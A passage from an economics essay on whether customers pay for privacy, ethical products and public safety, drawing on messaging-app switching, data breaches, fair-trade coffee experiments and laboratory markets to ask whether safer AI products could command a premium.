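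WhatsApp postponed the deadline to May and then dropped its threat to cut people off. WhatsApp still grew, from a reported 2 billion users in February 2020 to more than 3 billion monthly users in 2025, according to Meta. Signal had about 70 million monthly users in 2024 by outside estimates, so it kept many of the people it had gained, but it remained roughly a fortieth of WhatsApp's size.

The pattern is similar to the surge in Claude's downloads during the Pentagon dispute. In both cases, people learned of a free alternative through a public quarrel and could install it quickly without deleting what they already had.

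However, people can't easily leave a messaging app unless their friends leave too. If 3% of a person's contacts have Signal, she still needs WhatsApp to reach the other 97%. People can switch AI assistants without their friends switching, so a careless AI developer could probably lose more customers than WhatsApp's survival suggests.

### After a data breach

When criminals steal a company's data, its customers learn that its protection failed. Customers almost never find out about such failures with a credence good. TalkTalk, a British internet provider with about 4 million customers, suffered a well-publicised cyberattack in October 2015. It lost 101,000 customers the following quarter and attributed 95,000 of those losses, about 2.4% of its customers, to the attack. Many of those who stayed were presumably under contract or doubted that a rival would be safer.

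Thieves stole the details of about 40 million payment cards from the American retailer Target before Christmas 2013. Sales at comparable stores fell 2.5% that quarter from a year earlier, even though Target offered a 10% discount on the weekend after it announced the breach. A year later, sales rose 3.8%, to about 1% above their level before the breach. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, surveyed about 2,000 adults in 2015 and found that only 11% of those who had received notice of a breach stopped dealing with the company.

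When so few customers leave, reputation alone keeps a seller honest only if customers pay a large premium. In the example based on Klein and Leffler's theory, a premium of 0.20 a year was enough if all the customers found out within a year and left. If they all find out but only 2.4% leave, the seller needs a premium of about 8.30 on a service that costs 12 to provide. Fines, lawsuits and the cost of repairs therefore probably do more than lost customers to make companies protect data.

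Equifax, a credit-reporting company, lost even less. A breach in 2017 exposed data on about 147 million people, but its revenue rose slightly the next year. Most of these people had never chosen Equifax and had no business to take elsewhere, because its main customers are the lenders who buy reports about them.

### What carries over to AI

People choose privacy when it is free, easy and visible, but a minority pays for it. AI assistants fit this pattern so far, since only 18% of the users Zou surveyed had ever paid for better privacy. A company that charged extra for a private mode in its AI assistant would probably sell it to a small group of users, some of whom would pay a lot.

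A developer that made privacy the default would protect nearly all its users, but any premium would come from gaining or keeping customers. It would also find it hard to remove that protection later. The gift-card experiment suggests that people value privacy much more when they already have it than when they would have to pay for it. That fits the reaction of Anthropic's business customers when its retention rule ended an arrangement they already had, though they also had legal reasons to object. Surveys of what people would pay for an extra safeguard may therefore greatly underestimate how many would leave if a developer removed one.

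Privacy is also harder to sell than accuracy because users rarely see it fail. For data security, the Pittsburgh experiment suggests that a simple rating shown when people choose a product, such as in an app store, could shift sales toward more secure products even at slightly higher prices. An AI rating would need to check how developers handle data as well as what their policies promise, because otherwise a developer could earn the top rating by rewriting its policy.

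This evidence is less informative about public safety. Refusing to be tracked protects the person who refuses, whatever other people do. Users can't opt out of the risk of an engineered pandemic in the same way, because that risk depends on what the developer allows everyone else to do. The students who gave away their friends' email addresses for a pizza are probably the closest parallel in these experiments, because their friends lost the privacy.

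Privacy can also protect wrongdoers, which is why Anthropic introduced its retention rule. Signal can't read messages from fraudsters or journalists, and it advertises this as a feature.

Defaults might help public safety more than prices do. If a developer builds a safeguard against misuse into every plan, and it rarely gets in the way, most users will leave it on, much as they once left Apple's tracking settings alone. Users will have no reason to pay for it, so the developer must be willing to cover the cost.

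## Fair trade and other ethical products

Fair-trade coffee is much the same drink as other coffee, and the benefit of buying it goes to the farmer. Crash protection and data privacy, by contrast, mainly protect the buyer. Ethical products are therefore the closest established market to safety that protects the public. If people reliably pay more for ethical products, they might also pay more for an AI system that criminals find harder to misuse.

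### Saying and buying

*Is There Consumer Demand for Fair Labor Standards?* (Hiscox and Smyth) cites a 1999 survey in which 76% of respondents said they would pay $25 for a $20 garment if it was certified as not made in a sweatshop. It also describes an experiment in which a Michigan department store sold two identical groups of athletic socks, one of them labelled "Good Working Conditions". When the prices were equal, 43% of customers bought the labelled socks. When the labelled socks cost more, about 25% did. The survey and the experiment covered different products and markups, so their results aren't directly comparable, but more people usually say they would pay extra for ethical products than actually do.

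Part of the gap arises because survey respondents overstate what they would pay when they don't have to pay it, which economists call hypothetical bias. In experiments that compare answers to the same question with and without real money, the hypothetical answers are typically about a third higher, and sometimes several times higher.

Overstating what they would pay doesn't necessarily inflate the percentage premium that people report for ethical products. If someone overstates the value of both a plain shirt and an ethical one by a third, the ratio between them stays the same. The premium grows only if she overstates the ethical shirt's value by a larger percentage, and she has a reason to, because it is embarrassing to tell a pollster that she doesn't mind sweatshops.

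The rest of the gap arises in the shop, where shoppers could spend the extra $5 on something else. Some never notice the label. If nobody had read the labels on the socks, about half the customers would have picked the labelled ones, so the actual share of 43% suggests that many missed or ignored the labels.

Others doubt the label, with some justification, because they can't inspect the factory and competing labels set different standards. An article in Boston Review criticizes a rating that placed companies with a weak fair-trade standard for clothing above Alta Gracia, a brand that paid its workers a living wage. The author discloses a connection with the Worker Rights Consortium, which wrote Alta Gracia's labour standard, so the criticism comes from an interested party. An ordinary shopper would have had no way to tell whether it was right.

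Sales can understate concern as well. A shopper who would gladly pay more may not find an ethical shirt in her size.

### The average premium

*The Role of the Beneficiary in Willingness to Pay* (Tully and Winer, 2014) combined more than 80 published and unpublished papers on socially responsible products. The mean premium was 16.8%, and on average 60% of respondents were willing to pay something extra.

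Their own summary for New York University, *NYU Stern Study Shows Customers Are Willing to Pay More*, gives the premium as 17.3% rather than 16.8%, and applies it only to the people who would pay extra. If 16.8% is the average among willing buyers, the average over everybody is about 10%. If it already includes the 40% who would pay nothing, the willing buyers would pay about 28% extra, and a seller could do well by charging a high price to a minority.

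People were willing to pay the most for products that benefit humans, for example through better working conditions, less for products that benefit animals, and the least for products that benefit the environment. Certification raised willingness to pay by an average of 7%.

*Fast Fashion or Clean Clothes?*, by Ravi and Teitelbaum, also found that consumers often respond strongly to labour certificates, which benefit workers, even though companies heavily advertise environmental ones. Its choice experiments about clothing compared demand for workers' right to organise with demand for other labour and environmental standards. The experiments measured stated preferences, but Ravi and Teitelbaum note that many of the results match those of field experiments.

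### Coffee in 26 stores

Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira (2015), in *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*, tested how real shoppers respond to the fair-trade label. In 2008 and 2009, an American grocery chain let them change the labels and prices of two coffees sold from bulk bins in 26 New England stores. Both coffees met fair-trade standards.

The researchers paired stores with similar sales and locations, and randomly chose one store in each pair to start with a Fair Trade label on the bins. The other store started with a label of the same size and colour that carried only the supplier's name, because shoppers sometimes respond to any new sticker. After four weeks the stores swapped labels, so the researchers could compare each store with itself.

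In a second experiment, every store had a Fair Trade label. The researchers raised the price of both coffees by $1 a pound in half the stores at a time, and the labels in those stores linked the higher price to fair trade.

| Coffee | Usual price per pound | Change in sales from the label | Change in sales from the $1 increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| French Roast | $11.99 | +8% | +2% |
| Coffee blend | $10.99 | +13% | −30% |
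| Both together | – | +10% | −17% |

Coffee with the label sold better at the usual price, though the 8% increase for French Roast could be due to chance. Some of the extra sales replaced sales from neighbouring bins. Sales of an unlabelled darker French Roast, presumably the closest substitute, fell by about 9%.

French Roast buyers hardly reacted to an 8% price increase. In earlier years, a price change of that size would have shifted sales of an unlabelled coffee by about a third. Buyers of the cheaper blend reacted almost as strongly as they would have without the label, and many seem to have switched to the only other coffee that still cost $10.99.

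The French Roast result is less certain than it looks, because the data are compatible with anything from a 13% fall in sales to an 18% rise. The comparison with earlier years also relies on promotions, when the store cut prices and shoppers may have stocked up. But even a 13% fall would be much smaller than a third.

These shoppers were also unusual. The chain charged relatively high prices and supported social causes, and about 90% of the customers the researchers interviewed knew what the label meant. In earlier national surveys, only 23% to 39% of Americans recognised it.

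An average store sold about 17 pounds of French Roast a week, so the premium of $1 a pound brought in only about $17. Fair-trade rules at the time gave farmers 20 cents a pound above the market price, about a fifth of the premium. The label didn't state the farmers' share, but French Roast buyers were evidently willing to pay the premium without knowing it.

### A label without an inspector

Hiscox and Smyth ran a rougher test in 2005 at ABC Carpet and Home, an expensive furnishings store in Manhattan. The store designed a label, "Fair and Square", and put it beside one of two brands of candles and one of two brands of towels. At unchanged prices, sales of the labelled brands rose by about 10%, which could have been chance. When the store kept the label and raised the labelled brands' prices by 10%, sales of the labelled candles rose by 16% and sales of the labelled towels by 34%. With a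 20% price increase, they rose by 26% and 32%.

These results are weaker than they seem. The weekly figures are in dollars, so part of the increase comes from the higher price. If revenue rises 26% when the price rises 20%, the store has sold only 5% more candles. The labelled candles brought in only about $140 to $250 a week, so a few large orders could have changed the result. At the 20% markup, revenue from the labelled towels was 21% lower than at the start, and the reported increase is relative to what the researchers estimated the store would have sold at that time of year. Hiscox later worked on the coffee experiment, which he and his colleagues designed to avoid problems like these.

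Both brands of each product met the standard on the label, and the researchers chose arbitrarily which one to label. Sales of the unlabelled towels still fell by about a quarter during the markups, as customers moved to a brand that, as far as anyone knew, treated its workers no better. The store based the label on letters from the manufacturers, without any outside inspection.

Similarly, an AI developer that was first to advertise a safeguard could take customers from a rival that had the same safeguard but didn't advertise it. This gives developers a good reason to advertise, but a weaker reason to be careful if buyers respond about equally to checked and unchecked claims.

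### Sparing a stranger in the laboratory

In a laboratory market, researchers can set exactly how much each purchase hurts or helps someone else, whereas they can't trace fair-trade money from a supermarket till to the farmer. *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (Bartling and Weber, 2013) describes such a market, built in Zurich. Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015) published the study under the same title and added a comparison with China.

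Each market had six sellers, five buyers and five bystanders, who made no decisions. Everybody started each round with 100 points, and every product was worth 50 points to its buyer. Sellers could offer a harmful or a harmless version. The harmful version cost nothing to make but took 60 points from a bystander if sold. The harmless version cost the seller 10 points to make. If everybody were selfish, sellers would offer only the harmful version, and competition would drive its price to zero.

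The harmless version made up half of purchases in the first three rounds, then between 42% and 46% for the rest of the 24 rounds. Its price was 2.7 points higher than the harmful version's in the first six rounds and 4.8 points higher in the last six, so by the end buyers and sellers were each paying about half the cost of avoiding the harm.

A buyer who values a stranger's money at 8% or more of her own would pay 4.8 points to save somebody else 60. To pay for the safeguard against scammers in the earlier example, she would have to value it at 50% or more. Yet buyers in the laboratory still chose the harmful version in more than half of their purchases, even though sparing a bystander a loss of about 15 Swiss francs cost them little more than one.

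When Bartling and Weber ran the market with eight sellers instead of six, prices fell and the harmless version's share rose to 54%. The rise could be chance, but the added competition at least didn't drive the harmless version out. Bartling and Weber suggest that lower prices left buyers better off and so more willing to pay for somebody else's benefit. However, these sellers competed on price and, unlike AI developers, couldn't gain by releasing a product sooner.

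In two other versions of the experiment, buyers saw only the prices unless they clicked a button to learn which products were harmful. Clicking was free in one version and cost one point, worth a quarter of a franc, in the other. Buyers looked 73% of the time when it was free and 42% of the time when it cost a point. The harmless product's share fell slightly in both versions, to about 40%. Buyers who didn't look usually bought the harmful product. Some presumably didn't care, and others may have preferred not to know.

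The Swiss results may not hold everywhere. Bartling and colleagues found that harmful products were significantly more common in the Chinese markets than in the Swiss ones, even though Swiss and Chinese participants showed about the same concern for others outside a market. In both countries, people in markets showed less concern for others than people who made a comparable choice alone.

In a better-known experiment, by Armin Falk and Nora Szech in 2013, participants could earn money by letting a mouse die, and they did so more readily when they traded with each other. This seemed to show that markets erode morals. *Does market interaction erode moral values?*, by Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir, reproduced the main result, but further versions of the experiment showed that the decline in moral behavior came from playing repeatedly, not from trading. If that is right, buying AI in a market shouldn't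 by itself make people care less about strangers, but having to decide repeatedly might.

Public discussion could promote socially responsible behaviour in markets, according to a 2024 study reported by idw, a German science news service. The study didn't cover participants of different nationalities or incomes, who might find it harder to agree. The Pentagon dispute, a public argument about what AI companies owe other people, may have had a similar effect on AI users.

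Altruism is easier in the laboratory than in real life because each purchase certainly hurts or spares one person in the same room, and the buyer knows by how much. A customer who switches to a more careful AI developer can't know whether anyone will be safer as a result.

### Sales, and what happens when money is short

American sales of fair-trade goods grew by nearly 40% a year between 1999 and 2008, according to Hainmueller and colleagues. But sales were still only about $1.4 billion in 2011, less than $5 a person, and fair-trade coffee made up a little over 3% of the retail coffee market. Yet in a 2006 survey, more than three quarters of coffee buyers said they would pay at least 50 cents more a pound for it.

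Much of that growth didn't depend on a premium. Hainmueller and colleagues cite research showing that most of the largest American coffee retailers charged the same for fair-trade coffee as for comparable coffees. They could afford to because certification adds very little to the cost of a pound of roasted beans. In Britain, coffee with any kind of "green" label cost about 11% more on average, but that figure combines fair trade with organic, which many people buy for their own health.

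French Roast buyers in the coffee experiment accepted the price increase even though it came during a severe recession, when other shops were cutting prices. One might otherwise expect people to buy fewer ethical products when their incomes fall, because Bartling, Valero and Weber found in a laboratory market that raising buyers' incomes increased the share of responsible purchases.

British sales suggest that it matters whether customers or companies pay the extra cost of ethical products. In 2009, during the recession, sales of organic food, which usually costs more, fell by about 13%, while sales of Fairtrade goods rose by about 12%. That summer Cadbury switched Dairy Milk, one of the country's most popular chocolate bars, to Fairtrade cocoa without raising the price, so people who had never thought about cocoa farmers began to support them by buying their usual bar.

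An AI safeguard included in every subscription would be similarly protected from customers' budget cuts, though not from the developer's. An optional safeguard at an extra charge would probably be one of the first things companies cut to reduce their AI spending.

### What a safety label would need

A fair-trade label has several advantages that help it sell coffee, and a label for public safety in AI could have some of them.

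Independent checking is the easiest of these for AI developers to arrange. The 7% gain that Tully and Winer found is modest, and ABC's label helped sell towels without such checking. But checking also stops a careless developer from making the same claim as a careful one. An auditor could test whether an assistant refuses to help with cyberattacks, and repeat the test after each update. It is much harder to certify that a developer would handle a future, more dangerous model responsibly.

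The claim also has to be simple. "Farmers got a better price" fits on a small sticker, and "Independent testers couldn't get this assistant to help with a scam" almost would. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, with its thresholds, safeguards and exceptions, would not, which may be one reason customers hardly reacted when the company loosened it. Showing the cost of the good cause separately from the price of the product seems to help too. In an experiment with real purchases, doing this for fair-trade products was associated with a 20% increase in purchases of them.

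Finally, buyers pay more for products that benefit people than for those that benefit the environment. Safeguards against fake nude images, scams and harm to children protect people whom a buyer can easily picture. An engineered pandemic would hurt far more people, but nobody can identify them in advance.

Buyers who cared about the number of people harmed would pay much more to prevent a pandemic. If one customer's choice lowered the risk of catastrophe by one part in a trillion, as in the earlier calculation, the benefit to Americans as a whole would be worth about $3,400. A customer who gave strangers the same 8% weight as the laboratory buyers did would pay up to about $270 for it. Hardly anybody would pay that much, because people don't multiply a tiny probability by 340 million people, and because nobody knows whether the true reduction in risk is one part in a trillion or zero.

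Whether safer AI could sell the way fair trade products do depends a lot on why people buy ethical products. Some may want to improve the farmer's life. Others may enjoy feeling they have done something good, which economists call a "warm glow". A developer could appeal to this second group even if each customer's effect on the risk were negligible. Customers who want results would need to see some, and a developer would have less to show them the better it prevented catastrophes.

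The evidence slightly favours the view that buyers care about results, not only the warm glow of buying ethically. Hainmueller and colleagues mention a study in which people offered more for fair-trade goods after reading how many farmers the programme helped, and another in which eBay buyers paid more when a larger share of the price went to charity. But French Roast buyers paid an extra dollar without learning how much of it the farmers would get, which suggests that a warm glow can be enough for a small premium.

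The coffee experiment would be easy to copy with AI models. A service that offers many models could show a random half of its customers a label beside one model, confirming that it passed an independent misuse test. The other half would see a label of the same size with only the developer's name. After a few weeks, the service could raise that model's price by 8%. Both groups would be offered the same model, so any difference in use would come from the label.

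### Do companies pay for strangers' safety?

Unlike shoppers, most of the leading AI developers' business customers spend somebody else's money. A manager who chooses an AI supplier has to justify the choice to colleagues, and the procurement surveys contain no evidence that protecting strangers counts as a justification.

Starbucks, McDonald's and Walmart have all sold fair-trade coffee. Their customers can see the fair-trade logo, so a company without any ethical motive might stock the coffee to please them. But a bank's customers usually can't see which AI model its chatbot uses. If banks displayed an independent safety mark on their chatbots, customers' concern for other people might give the banks a reason to pay for a model from a more careful developer.

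Owners and managers can also have moral scruples. In the Zurich market, sellers gave up some profit to offer the harmless product, and Bartling and Weber found that some did so out of a persistent concern for others. But those sellers were students who did not need anyone's approval. A founder who owns her company can make the same choice, while a listed company's purchasing department would need approval from people whose job is to control costs.

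Researchers could test whether people value safer AI differently at home and at work by giving managers the same choice experiment twice, once as household buyers and once on behalf of their employers. If managers would pay, say, 5% more at home for an assistant that is harder for fraudsters to use, but nothing extra at work, a survey of individual users would overestimate what their employers would pay. Developers that sell mostly to businesses would then have little to gain from a reputation for protecting the public.
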